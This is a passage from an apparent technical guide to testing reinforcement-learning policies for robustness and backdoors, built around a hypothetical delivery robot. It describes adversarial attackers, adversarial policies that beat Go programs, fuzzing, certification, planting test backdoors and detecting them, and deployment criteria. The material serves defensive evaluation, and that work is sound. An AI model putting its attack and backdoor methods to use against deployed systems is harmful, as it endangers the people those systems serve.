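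Planning disturbances ahead to minimize a policy's return is itself a reinforcement learning problem. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021) therefore freezes the policy under test and trains a second network to output disturbances that minimize its return. Any disturbance that exceeds the limit is cut back to it. With unlimited training and a perfect network, this method would find the worst case. A real attacker network is only an approximation, so the worst-case return may be lower than any it finds.

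### Three ways to look for failures

Besides training an attacker, testers can use *fuzzing*, an automated search for situations where the policy fails, or *certification*, which proves a lower bound on the return.

| Method | What the tester varies | What a result means | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack search | Observations, at every step | The worst-case return is no higher than the lowest return found | That no stronger attack exists |
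| Fuzzing | The starting situation | The policy fails in these situations | How often failures happen in normal use, or what a deliberate attacker could do |
| Certification | Random noise added to observations | The average return stays above a proved value, with high probability | Anything about larger disturbances, other kinds of attack or single episodes |

### Attack search

Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning*, tested eight training methods on three simulated robots. They trained 2,328 attackers against each resulting policy, compared with 30 to 216 in earlier studies. The attackers belong to three families. Robust SARSA (RS) learns to estimate the return that follows each of the victim's actions and uses the estimates to choose disturbances, while SA-RL and PA-AD each train an attacking policy.

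The table shows the average return of four of the policies on Walker2d, a two-legged walking robot, against the strongest attacker in each family.

| Training method | No attack | RS | SA-RL | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WocaR-RL | 6,403 | 185 | 257 | 284 |
| SA | 6,129 | 803 | 401 | 591 |
| RaC-Mono | 4,434 | 2,667 | 3,108 | 1,603 |
| RaC-Radial | 5,585 | 4,849 | 4,845 | 4,644 |

All four methods are supposed to produce robust policies. WocaR-RL favours actions that remain good under attack, and SA penalizes the policy for changing its behaviour when the observation changes slightly. The two RaC methods, which Andam and colleagues developed, adjust the weight on robustness during training, raising it whenever the policy falls short of a target.

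The WocaR-RL policy had the best ordinary score in the table, but its score fell by 97% under attack. Adding SA's penalty to WocaR-RL raised its worst result from 185 to 4,444 and lowered its ordinary score by a quarter. A team can't predict these results from a method's name or ordinary scores, so it has to test its own policy under attack.

Running the full set of attackers took about 1,382 CPU-hours for one policy on one task, whereas training the policy took two to three hours. A smaller team could begin with 40 RS attackers to discard the weakest policies, as Andam and colleagues did in their preliminary screening.

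The published averages probably overstate how well the policies perform, because they are interquartile means, which leave out the best and worst quarter of episodes. This makes comparisons between methods steadier, but a robot that crashed in one episode out of five could still get a good score. Under RS attack, RaC-Radial's return of 4,849 had a standard deviation of 2,002, so some episodes went much worse. The researchers also trained several policies with each method and reported the one that did best under attack, so another team's policy trained with the same method may do worse. For a safety assessment, the share of episodes that end in a crash matters more than the average return.

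### How a weak attack makes a defence look strong

A tester who had only SA-RL attackers would conclude that RaC-Mono keeps 70% of its return on Walker2d, but the same policy keeps 36% under PA-AD. The tester could run the SA-RL test correctly and still be unable to tell from its results that a better attacker exists.

The problem is worse when the attack isn't adapted to the defence. In *Advancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning with an Ensemble Defense Approach*, Mohan, Rößle and colleagues (2025) placed three filters between the observations and a simulated driving policy. One adds random noise, one rebuilds the observation with a network trained on clean data, and one is a subspace filter like the one used against backdoors. The policy then acts on the average of the three outputs.

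| Highway scenario | Average reward | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 30.63 | 0.03 |
| FGSM, no filter | 5.87 | 0.50 |
| FGSM, best result from a single filter | 7.15 | 0.24 |
| FGSM, all three filters | 18.38 | 0.09 |

In a simpler merging scenario, the combined filters restored the reward from 2.90 to 11.49, close to the unattacked 11.93, without any retraining. But the only attack tested was FGSM, a one-step method, and the published procedure calculates the disturbance for the policy without the filters. The filters then change the disturbance before it reaches the network. An attacker who knew about the filters would choose a disturbance that still worked after filtering.

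Mohan and colleagues don't test such an attacker, so it is unknown how much of the improvement would remain. Their results do show that the filters help against an attacker who has a copy of the policy but doesn't know about the filters. Neither of the two results tables shows how the filters perform without an attack. A team would need that result before installing them, because a filter that distorts clean observations could itself cause collisions.

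In a fair test, the evaluator trains or calculates the attack against the complete system, including its filters, and repeats this after every change to the defence. Raising the limit on the disturbance until the attacker can replace almost the entire observation also helps to check the attack. If the policy still drives well at that point, something is wrong with the attack.

### Opponents that win without playing well

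Other agents can disturb a policy without access to its sensors, because their behavior is part of what it observes. An *adversarial policy* controls an opponent that makes only legal moves but has learned which ones cause a particular victim to make mistakes. Unlike SCAB's agent, it attacks the victim after training and doesn't need a backdoor.

In *Adversarial Policies* (2020), Adam Gleave and colleagues trained opponents to defeat the policies controlling simulated humanoid robots. In one game, the victim robot had to run past its opponent. Instead of blocking the way, the opponent fell to the ground in odd positions, and the victim often fell over too. The victim did much better when the researchers hid the opponent's position from it, so the opponent had been winning mainly by affecting what the victim observed.

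Much stronger policies can also be vulnerable. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained adversaries against KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go better than any human, and won more than 97% of games. The adversaries played Go poorly but won by leading KataGo into serious blunders. The method also worked against other superhuman programs without further training, and human experts could learn it and win without a computer's help. Versions of KataGo that had trained against the attack were still vulnerable.

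Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then tried three defences. They trained the programs on hand-constructed positions resembling the attack, trained them in repeated rounds against new adversaries, and changed the network's architecture. Some of these defences stopped known attacks, but none withstood a new adversary trained against the defended program. Most of the new attacks were variations on the old one, which involves a group of stones joined in a ring, so the programs had learned to counter only particular examples of it.

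The test would be similar for the delivery robot, although a warehouse is less orderly than a Go board. The makers freeze the finished policy and train an adversary, which controls a second simulated robot, to reduce the delivery robot's return. The adversary may do only what a real robot in the aisle could do. Some of its successes will not reveal a flaw in the policy, because a robot parked across a narrow aisle would block any policy. To filter these out, the makers can rerun the same encounters with a different policy controlling the delivery robot and examine those that only the original policy fails. Whenever they retrain the policy to fix a problem, they also need to train a new adversary, since reusing the old one would repeat the mistake that the Go results exposed.

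### Fuzzing

A fuzzer searches for situations in which the policy fails, without using a hostile driver or false sensor readings. It starts from a collection of situations, changes them slightly, runs the policy in each, and keeps those that seem most promising for further changes. For the delivery robot, the situations could differ in the robot's starting position and the arrangement of shelves and pallets.

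*Evaluating Fuzz Testing for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Kang, You and colleagues, 2026) compared five fuzzers with random testing. Each method ran five times on each of three tasks, for 12 hours per run. The table shows four of the six methods on BipedalWalker, in which a two-legged robot crosses rough ground, and CARLA, a driving simulator.

| Method | Tests, BipedalWalker | Unique crashes, BipedalWalker | Kinds of crash, BipedalWalker | Unique crashes, CARLA | Kinds of crash, CARLA |
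|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MDPFuzz | 359,301 | 11,945 | 13.0 | 291 | 2.0 |
| QDFuzz | 131,919 | 7,330 | 16.4 | 195 | 4.2 |
| Random testing | 444,764 | 8,026 | 15.8 | 157 | 6.2 |
| SeqDivFuzz | 7,413 | 97 | 2.0 | 77 | 8.4 |

MDPFuzz found the most crashes, but many of them were similar. Kang and colleagues count two crashes as different if the starting situation or the path to the crash differs at all. When they grouped MDPFuzz's 11,945 crashes by behaviour, they found about 13 kinds, fewer than random testing had found. In CARLA, MDPFuzz found nearly twice as many crashes as random testing but only a third as many kinds. The number of kinds will matter more to the engineers who have to fix the robot.

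Random testing did well because it spends no time choosing what to try next. *Policy Testing with MDPFuzz (Replicability Study)* (2025) had already found that MDPFuzz works better without the part that steers it towards unexplored situations. Unlike a guided fuzzer's crash rate, the crash rate from random testing also estimates how often the policy fails in situations of the type tested. MDPFuzz's crash rate of 3.3% on BipedalWalker, against 1.8% for random testing, mostly reflects how intensively MDPFuzz searches for crashes. A team with one fuzzer should therefore run random tests as well. It should also run a second fuzzer if possible, because the fuzzers found crashes from almost entirely different starting situations.

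A fuzzer can also produce impossible situations, such as a delivery point walled in by shelves. Kang and colleagues count a crash only if a separate, very reliable policy succeeds in the same situation. This removes false alarms but also discards difficult situations in which both policies fail, some of which could be real hazards.

In another example from the study, a test made a repair look better than it was. The researchers retrained the BipedalWalker policy on crashes that QDFuzz had found. QDFuzz then found 41.5% fewer crashes, but MDPFuzz found 30.7% more, and the failure rate in ordinary random tests rose from 1.6% to 1.9%. Retraining on the few crashes from SeqDivFuzz reduced the number of crashes found by each of the six methods, by 2.0% to 79.5%. The variety of crashes used for a repair seems to matter more than their number, and only a method that didn't supply those crashes can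 show whether the repair worked.

Testing time depends mainly on the simulator. Each method ran only about 2,000 tests in CARLA in 12 hours, or about one every 20 seconds. At that rate, a search may easily miss a failure that requires an unusual combination of weather, traffic and route.

### Certification

Certification gives a guarantee instead of a list of failures. The usual method for reinforcement learning is *smoothing*, which adds random noise to every observation before the policy receives it. A small hostile shift then barely changes the distribution of the policy's inputs, so evaluators can prove a limit on how much the return can fall.

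Suppose the robot delivers its parcel with probability $p$ when it sees noisy observations. Under any attack within a total budget $\tau$, the probability is at least

$$\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\frac{\tau}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise and $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. If $p$ is 95% and both $\sigma$ and $\tau$ are 0.2, the guarantee is $\Phi(1.645-1)$, or 74%. With a budget of 0.6 it drops to 9%. More noise would make the guarantee decline more slowly, but would also make it harder for the robot to drive.

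In practice the tester has to estimate $p$. In *CAMP in the Odyssey*, Wang, Moore and colleagues (2025) play 10,000 episodes for each certificate. At 95% confidence, their general method would subtract about 1.4 percentage points from the observed rate, so if a robot delivered in 96.4% of the episodes, the tester could claim a rate of 95%.

CAMP trains policies to get better certificates. It widens the gap between the estimated returns of the best and second-best actions, so that a disturbance is less likely to reverse their order. In one version of CartPole, it doubled the certified return for disturbance budgets from 0.2 to 1.0, compared with ordinary training on noisy observations. The gains in Atari games were smaller. Training time rose from 0.42 to 0.93 GPU-hours for that version of CartPole, and from 14.60 to 29.75 for the game Freeway.

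The main weakness is the budget, which covers the whole episode and is the square root of the sum of all the squared changes. Shifting one reading by 0.05 at each of 200 steps uses $0.05\times\sqrt{200}$, or 0.71, so a guarantee for 0.2 wouldn't cover it. The budgets for images allow even less change in practice. Wang, Moore and colleagues report a clear improvement in Freeway for budgets up to 102, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 255. Turning one pixel from black to white in a single frame uses 255, so a guarantee for 102 doesn't cover a coloured square that stays in view for several seconds.

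The certificate also applies only to the policy with the noise switched on, so the makers lose the guarantee if they remove the noise before deployment because the robot drives better without it. The method in *CAMP in the Odyssey* works for a fixed set of actions, such as the delivery robot's four, but not for continuous motor commands.

Certificates are most useful alongside an attack search. The worst-case return lies between the certified value and the lowest return any attack achieved, if both tests use the same policy, noise and budget. A wide gap between them means that the proof is too cautious or the attacks are too weak. The CAMP policies had higher returns under attack than their certificates guaranteed, partly because the attacks began using their budget at the first step instead of reserving it for when it would do the most harm.

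A guaranteed average can still hide disasters. If the robot earns 6 in 95% of episodes and −50 in the rest, its average is a respectable 3.2. Li, Panda and Xiang (2026), in *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations*, certify a different quantity that gives more weight to bad results:

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\log \mathbb{E}\left[e^{\beta R}\right]$$

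where $R$ is the return and a negative $\beta$ expresses aversion to risk. With $\beta=-0.1$, the same robot scores −20.7. Their derivation assumes that the attacker disturbs only the first observation. They argue that this still captures lasting effects, because an early error changes everything that follows, but a team should check whether a certificate rests on such an assumption before relying on it for an attacker who is present throughout.

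### Motors, scalers, filters and compressed networks

Most work on robustness concerns false observations, so methods for testing a policy against tampered actions are less developed. *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) describes two models of such tampering. In one, the attacker has a fixed probability of replacing the policy's action. In the other, the attacker mixes a share of a hostile action into the policy's action at every step. If the policy sets a wheel speed of 0.5 and the attacker contributes 10% of a command of −1, the wheel receives 0.9 × 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.35. The makers can train an attacker for either model as they would train one to tamper with observations. Testing with the mixed version also gives a rough idea of how the robot would cope with a worn motor.

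No published study seems to test the observation scaler, the action filter or numerical compression of the network as separate components. Mohan and colleagues come closest in their experiments, but they treat their observation filters as a defence and don't examine how a filter might itself fail. Until such a study exists, a team has to design its own checks, and fairly simple ones would cover the obvious faults.

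For the scaler, the team can feed the same raw readings through the training version and the robot's version and compare the outputs. A new camera that reports centimetres instead of millimetres would make everything look ten times closer. Some scalers keep updating their average and standard deviation as new data arrive. If these updates continue after deployment, somebody could use false readings to gradually distort the scaled values. For example, a scaler that subtracts an average of 2 metres and divides by a standard deviation of 1 turns a shelf at 1 metre into −1. If false readings raise the standard deviation to 2, the same shelf becomes −0.5. Freezing both statistics before deployment prevents this.

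An action filter sits between the policy and the motors, usually to smooth jerky movements or enforce a speed limit. A filter that averages the last five commands takes five steps to stop the robot completely after the policy outputs a stop command. The team can measure this delay by replaying recorded actions through the filter, and should check that an emergency stop bypasses the filter.

Compression stores the network's weights with fewer digits so that the network can run on a small processor. Most decisions will stay the same, but close ones may change. If turning left has an estimated return of 5.02 and stopping has 4.98, rounding both to one decimal place produces a tie. A team should run the original and compressed networks on the same recorded observations and examine the states where they disagree. Attack results for the original network may not apply to the compressed one, because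 an attacker benefits most from the close decisions that compression can change. The final attack search should therefore use the compressed network with the robot's own scaler and action filter, and express the limit on disturbances in millimetres.

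## Designing the assessment and judging its results

The delivery robot's makers could spend months on checks, so they need to decide which to do first. The order depends partly on what each check costs and whether the team has the access it needs. For example, a team without training records has nothing to compare a log with. A part that could make the robot hit someone deserves attention before one that could only make it late. Some checks are also risky, such as opening a downloaded policy file on a machine that stores passwords.

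### An order of work

| Step | Work | Access needed | Rough cost | Reason to stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Complete the inventory and threat models, and fix all versions | Code, accounts | Days | Nobody knows where a part came from |
| 2 | Check hashes and file formats, and test the cluster's isolation | Files, network | Hours to days | A hash doesn't match, or there are signs of an intruder |
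| 3 | Review short components, recalculate rewards and compare logs | Source code, training records | Days to weeks | Unexplained changes to states, actions or rewards |
| 4 | Retrain with suspect parts replaced | The whole pipeline, trusted replacements | Weeks of computing | Dangerous behaviour disappears when one part does |
| 5 | Search the policy for backdoors | The policy, a simulator | Days to weeks | A dangerous trigger |
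| 6 | Run attack searches, fuzzing and hostile opponents | The robot's complete software, a simulator | Weeks | Collisions under realistic attacks |
| 7 | Supervise trips in the warehouse | The robot | Weeks of staff time | More failures than the agreed limit |

The first two steps take little effort, and a failure in either makes later results worthless. For example, if an intruder controls the cluster, retraining on it in step 4 may just produce more tampered policies. A buyer who has only the policy file can check its hash and format and, with a suitable simulator, search it for backdoors. Steps 6 and 7 also require the robot and its complete software. For everything else, the buyer should ask the seller for records.

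The delivery robot fails step 1 twice. Its makers don't know which version of the wrapper they trained with, and they kept no hash of the starting policy. They could investigate both, but writing a new wrapper and retraining from fresh weights would probably be faster. The remaining steps then apply to the new policy.

### Replacing one component at a time

Component substitution means retraining the policy with one part replaced by a trusted equivalent and comparing the results. To check the PPO library, the makers would train several policies with it and several with an independent implementation, changing nothing else. Each policy within a group needs a different *random seed*, the number that determines its initial weights and the random events in its training.

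Random seeds alone can produce large differences in results. For *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017), researchers trained ten policies on a simulated running task, with identical settings except for the seed, and split them into two groups of five. A standard statistical test found a significant difference between the groups (p = 0.0016). If the groups had used different libraries, the researchers might have attributed the difference to the libraries.

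Published advice on the number of seeds ranges from five to 100 or more. McFadden, Foley and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, recommend at least five, and 20 or 50 for stronger claims. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) warns that five is almost always too few for strong claims, and that even 30 can be too few if results are heavily skewed. *Position* (2024), a paper on the limits of benchmarking, found that a common type of confidence interval was unreliable with fewer than 100 seeds per algorithm and task. It aimed to compare many algorithms across many tasks, which is more demanding than comparing two versions of a library.

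*How Many Random Seeds?* (Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer, 2018) explains how the number of seeds affects the chance of a wrong conclusion. Suppose the robot's average return varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 1.5. With five seeds per version, a t-test has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 3, half the robot's usual return of 6. With 20 seeds per version, it has the same chance of detecting a difference of about 1.4.

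Even 20 seeds may be too few to show whether a change helps. McFadden and colleagues changed how an environment describes its state to an agent that looks for security holes in websites. Across 20 runs, the share of holes found rose from 75.2% (95% confidence interval 59.4% to 90.9%) to 85.3% (76.7% to 94.0%). They call this a significant improvement, but the intervals overlap heavily and the difference is only slightly larger than its standard error.

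Comparing returns is also a poor way to find a backdoor, since a backdoored policy can earn a normal return. The makers should save a fixed set of observations, including possible triggers, and compare the actions that each policy chooses. Suppose all five policies trained with the original library drive forward at a coloured square, and none of the five trained with the replacement does. If the library made no difference, the chance that the five that drive forward would all be in the original group is 1 in 252. A team that compares thousands of observations will see some splits like this by chance, so it should repeat any striking result with new seeds.

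Substitution has several limits:

- Both versions may share a fault. Two PPO libraries may rely on the same release of PyTorch, and every run on a compromised cluster is open to the same intruder.
- If the trigger never appears in the comparison, the policies may behave identically.
- An honest replacement can change behaviour too, because two programs rarely implement an algorithm in exactly the same way. Comparing two trusted versions with each other shows how much difference is normal.
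- If two parts plant the same backdoor, replacing either one leaves the backdoor in place.

A team that has trusted equivalents of every part may not need a diagnosis, because it can build the production policy from them. Diagnosis by substitution is more useful when the original part performs better than its trusted equivalent, or when other products depend on the original and someone needs to know whether it is at fault.

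### The cost of testing combinations

Suppose the makers have a current version and a trusted version of each of six parts: the simulator, wrapper, reward function, PPO library, starting policy and cluster. The trusted starting policy has newly initialized weights. Each training run takes six hours, and the makers run each configuration with five seeds.

| Design | Configurations | Training runs | Time on one machine |
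|---|---|---|---|
| Every combination | 2⁶ = 64 | 320 | 80 days |
| The current pipeline, then one part changed at a time | 1 + 6 = 7 | 35 | 8.75 days |
| Every pair of versions at least once | 6 | 30 | 7.5 days |

Changing one of the six parts at a time shows the effect of each replacement, but not the effect of changing two parts together. This limitation matters for training techniques because some combinations that Ma and colleagues tested strengthened backdoors more than any single technique did.

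The cheapest design covers every pair of versions in six configurations, where C is current and T is trusted:

| Configuration | Simulator | Wrapper | Reward function | PPO library | Starting policy | Cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | C | C | C | C | C | C |
| 2 | T | T | T | C | C | T |
| 3 | T | T | C | T | C | C |
| 4 | T | C | T | C | T | T |
| 5 | C | T | C | T | T | T |
| 6 | C | C | T | T | T | C |

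The simulator and the PPO library are both current in configuration 1 and both trusted in configuration 3. Only the simulator is trusted in configurations 2 and 4, and only the library is trusted in 5 and 6. All four combinations also appear for each of the other 14 pairs, so any problem that arises whenever two particular versions are used together will occur in at least one configuration.

This design doesn't isolate the effect of each part, because it gives only six averages from which to calculate seven unknowns (the starting level and six effects). If the robot misbehaved only in configuration 1, the cause could be the current simulator together with the current starting policy, or the current wrapper together with the current reward function, among other combinations. The makers would need more runs to identify the cause. Eight well-chosen configurations (40 runs) can separate the six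 effects, provided that the parts don't interact.

### Planting backdoors to test the search

A search that finds no backdoor may have missed one. A team can measure how often this happens by planting harmless backdoors, called *positive controls*, in copies of its own policy and running the same search on them.

Reese and colleagues report that evaluators in the TrojAI programme built 19,264 models, about half of them with backdoors. Roughly 1,900 were reinforcement-learning policies. The evaluators published some of the models, with labels, to help developers build detectors. They kept the others on a separate system and ran each detector there automatically, so that developers couldn't inspect those models.

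One group of test policies controls a simulated wheeled agent quite similar to the delivery robot. The agent has to reach a green target and avoid a red obstacle while other objects move around. When these objects move in a set formation around it, for example by flanking or following it, a backdoored agent heads for the obstacle instead.

Reese and colleagues measure detectors by AUC, the probability that a backdoored policy receives a higher suspicion score than a clean one. The average AUC was 0.950 on the wheeled agents, and 0.989 and 0.947 on two sets of grid-world policies. These averages include only detectors that met a minimum standard, so they overstate how well detectors perform overall. The developers also had 80 labelled examples of the wheeled agents, which a team assessing its own robot won't have unless it trains them.

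Detection accuracy depended on details that a team might not think to vary. For the wheeled agents, detectors classified 94.7% of cases correctly when the network was shallow and 84.4% when it had the default depth. They also did worse on agents that succeeded more often at their task. In one of the grid worlds, 12 of 17 detectors misclassified one policy with an unusual trigger pattern. Whoever makes the test copies should therefore use the production architecture, train the copies to the production standard, and plant several different triggers.

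If all the copies are made by training one policy a little further, their weights stay close together, so a backdoor is easier to detect by comparing weights than it would be in copies trained from scratch. If the threat model includes both a poisoned training run and a tampered download, the assessment needs both kinds of copy.

The test should also include some copies in which the planted backdoor works only half the time, because detectors can be much worse at finding weak backdoors. In one of TrojAI's language-model rounds, four detectors perfectly separated clean models from those whose backdoors worked more than 95% of the time. On 12 models with less reliable backdoors, the detectors' performance varied widely, and the worst did about as well as guessing. An earlier round showed only a slight drop.

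The person who plants the backdoors shouldn't run the search, and the searchers shouldn't know which copies are clean. TrojAI's developers could submit new versions of their detectors about every 12 hours and gradually fit them to the hidden test models. The evaluators kept a third set of models to check for this. The makers could also hold back some copies for a single final test. They should store the copies away from the robots so that nobody installs one by mistake.

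A control with few planted backdoors gives only a rough estimate of the detection rate. If the search finds 18 of 20, the true rate could be as low as 72% at 95% confidence. Using 72% rather than 90% is safer in the base-rate calculation for a negative result.

### How many trials are enough?

Suppose the robot makes 150 test trips without a collision. If the true collision rate is $p$ and the trips are independent, the chance of seeing no collisions is $(1-p)^{150}$. The upper 95% bound is the value of $p$ at which this chance falls to 5%:

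$$p = 1-0.05^{1/150} \approx 0.0198$$

The makers can therefore say that the collision rate is probably below about 2%. At 200 trips a day, a rate of 2% would mean four collisions a day. To bring the bound down to 0.1%, they would need about 3,000 trips without a collision. A single collision in the 150 trips would raise the bound from about 2% to about 3.1%. If they change the policy after a collision, the count starts again, because the earlier trips tested a different policy.

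Repeating routes makes the trips less independent, so running the same ten routes fifteen times gives much less information than 150 different trips, particularly in a simulator that behaves almost identically each time. The bound also applies only to the conditions tested. Trips on a dry floor with no coloured square in view provide no evidence about trips on a wet floor or with a square in view.

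A team can learn a great deal about a policy by testing it on 3,000 trips, but a policy from one training run is still only one example of what the training process produces.

### Common faults in evaluations

McFadden and colleagues reviewed 66 papers from 2018 to 2025 that apply reinforcement learning to security work, such as detecting intrusions or testing websites. They checked each paper for 11 common faults and found an average of 5.8. The review excludes research on attacks against the agents themselves, so its figures don't describe the literature on backdoors, but the same faults could occur in any evaluation of a learned policy.

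| Fault | Papers, fully | Papers, partly | Share of the 66 | How it might affect the delivery robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No proof that training had converged | 28 | 19 | 71.2% | The makers test a policy that was still changing |
| Missing training settings | 21 | 24 | 68.2% | Nobody can repeat the training run |
| No analysis of variation between runs | 38 | 6 | 66.7% | The makers test only a lucky seed |
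| Hidden information ignored | 20 | 20 | 60.6% | The policy acts as if nothing is behind a shelf |
| Changing conditions ignored | 23 | 13 | 54.5% | Shelves and other robots never move in the tests |
| Unclear source of improvement | 15 | 18 | 50.0% | A safety filter prevents the crashes, but the policy gets the credit |
| Oversimplified environment | 12 | 15 | 40.9% | The simulated aisles are empty |

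Two reviewers judged each paper separately and agreed on 81.5% of the classifications before discussing the rest. They gave authors the benefit of the doubt and chose papers from leading venues or with many citations, so less prominent work may well be worse.

The most common fault is failing to show that training has converged, which can invalidate a substitution test. McFadden and colleagues trained network-defence agents with four groups of settings, and two groups were still improving when training ended after 2.5 million steps. If agents trained with one version of a library learn more slowly but eventually perform as well, stopping training that early would make that version look defective. The makers should plot the return throughout training for every seed and continue training until the curves level off.

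An easy test can hide a difference between policies. In one study, two versions of an agent were trained to find database vulnerabilities, one only on websites that don't filter suspicious input and the other on filtered sites as well. On unfiltered sites, the two found 88.5% and 88.7% of the vulnerabilities. On filtered sites, the version with the broader training found 41.1% and the other found 29.8%.

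McFadden and colleagues also recommend testing a policy that acts at random. In their malware experiment, random actions achieved much of the success that the trained agents did. If a random policy rarely hits anything in the delivery robot's simulator, a trained policy's low collision rate there is weak evidence that it drives well.

### What the report should contain

An assessment report should let another team repeat the work and see what it left out. It needs:

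- the inventory, with hashes of the exact policy, scaler, action filter and other software that the team tested
- the threat models, including the attackers that the team decided not to consider
- the training settings, the length of training and the results for every seed, including failed runs
- for each check, what it could have found, how many trials it used and what it did find
- the planted backdoors that the search found and missed, by type of trigger
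- the components that nobody tested
- the name of whoever accepted each remaining risk

Averages should be reported with a measure of spread. McFadden and colleagues suggest 95% confidence intervals and *conditional value at risk*, the average of the worst few per cent of results. If a robot crashes on 5% of its trips, the worst 5% would average −50, however good the overall average is.

The assessment team should choose its measures and limits before it sees any results. In one TrojAI round, a team's later submissions improved its cross-entropy, which heavily penalizes confident mistakes, from 0.35 to 0.26. Its AUC rose only from 0.959 to 0.966. Most of the improvement in cross-entropy probably came from adjusting the detector's confidence, which did little to help it tell backdoored models from clean ones.

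### What should block deployment

Some findings should stop deployment whatever the average performance:

- A part of unknown origin could have influenced the policy, and nobody has retrained without it.
- An intruder had access to the training machines during or after the run.
- A trigger reliably causes a dangerous action, whether or not anyone planted it.
- A realistic attack causes collisions that no other safeguard prevents.
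- The upper bound on the collision rate is above the agreed limit.
- The robot's software differs from the version that the team tested.

A repaired policy has to meet the same conditions. TrojAI scored repairs by *fidelity*, which multiplies the proportional fall in attack success rate by the share of ordinary performance that remains. If a repair cuts the attack success rate from 90% to 9% and the share of successful deliveries from 98% to 94%, its fidelity is 0.9 × 0.96 = 0.86. That score is good when comparing repair methods, but the trigger still works 9% of the time, which could be unacceptable if it makes the robot hit people.

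Suppose the delivery robot's new policy passes the first four steps. The backdoor search finds nothing. The same search found 18 of 20 planted patches, but only 3 of 10 planted backdoors that respond to another robot's movements. The attack search finds a way to make the robot hit a shelf in one narrow aisle. In the wide aisles, the robot completes 150 supervised trips without a collision.

The makers could reasonably approve the robot for the wide aisles only, with no other robots nearby. An emergency stop should work independently of the policy. Because 150 trips can't rule out a collision every 50 trips or so, the speed limit has to be low enough that a collision wouldn't injure anyone. The narrow aisle would stay closed until a retrained policy withstands a new attack search, and other robots would stay away until the backdoor search can find more of the triggers that involve them.

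### Which changes require a new assessment

Small changes in test conditions can greatly change an agent's score. McFadden and colleagues trained agents to defend a simulated network in which the defender always moved before the attacker. The agents averaged −17.2 in that order and −72.7 when the attacker moved first (the best possible score is zero). Agents trained against an attacker who went straight for the critical server scored −19.0 against that attacker and −104.1 against one who took over other machines on the way.

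| Change | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| Any further training of the policy | All tests of the policy |
| A new version of the simulator, wrapper, buffer or library | Its hash and code review, then all tests of any policy trained with it |
| A new training technique, or a new combination | The planted-backdoor comparison and all tests of the policy |
| A new camera, scaler, action filter or compressed network | Tests of the complete robot software, including attack searches |
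| A new layout, floor surface or type of robot in the aisles | Fuzzing, opponent tests and supervised trips |
| A newly published attack or software flaw | The threat model and any checks that it affects |
| A break-in on the training cluster | Everything produced since the break-in |

A change of warehouse is easy to miss because no file changes. The makers should put the approved conditions in the robot's operating instructions, so that whoever moves the shelves knows to tell the makers.

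### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. According to the text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, developers must, "where appropriate", take measures "to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for" attacks, including poisoning of the training data, poisoning of pre-trained components, and inputs designed to cause mistakes. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, the instructions for use must also state the system's accuracy and how the developer measured it.

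These duties don't apply yet. National Law Review reports that an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 moved the start date for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in recruitment or critical infrastructure, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For high-risk AI embedded in regulated products, the date is now 2 August 2028, according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026). The delay gives the EU's standards committee time to publish standards on how to comply.

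Nolte and colleagues, in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, find shortcomings in Article 15 and hope to inform the standards and measurement methods that should support it. The article's passage on poisoning doesn't specify how many seeds, trials or planted backdoors would be enough, and developers will need that detail. Its wording also fits some parts of a reinforcement-learning pipeline better than others. A downloaded starting policy is clearly a pre-trained component, but a hostile simulator doesn't fit well under either "training data set" or NIST's category of training data control.

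A lawyer should determine whether the delivery robot counts as high-risk, and from what date. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI*, a guide to the amendment, treats machinery as a special case, so the makers shouldn't assume that either date applies to them.
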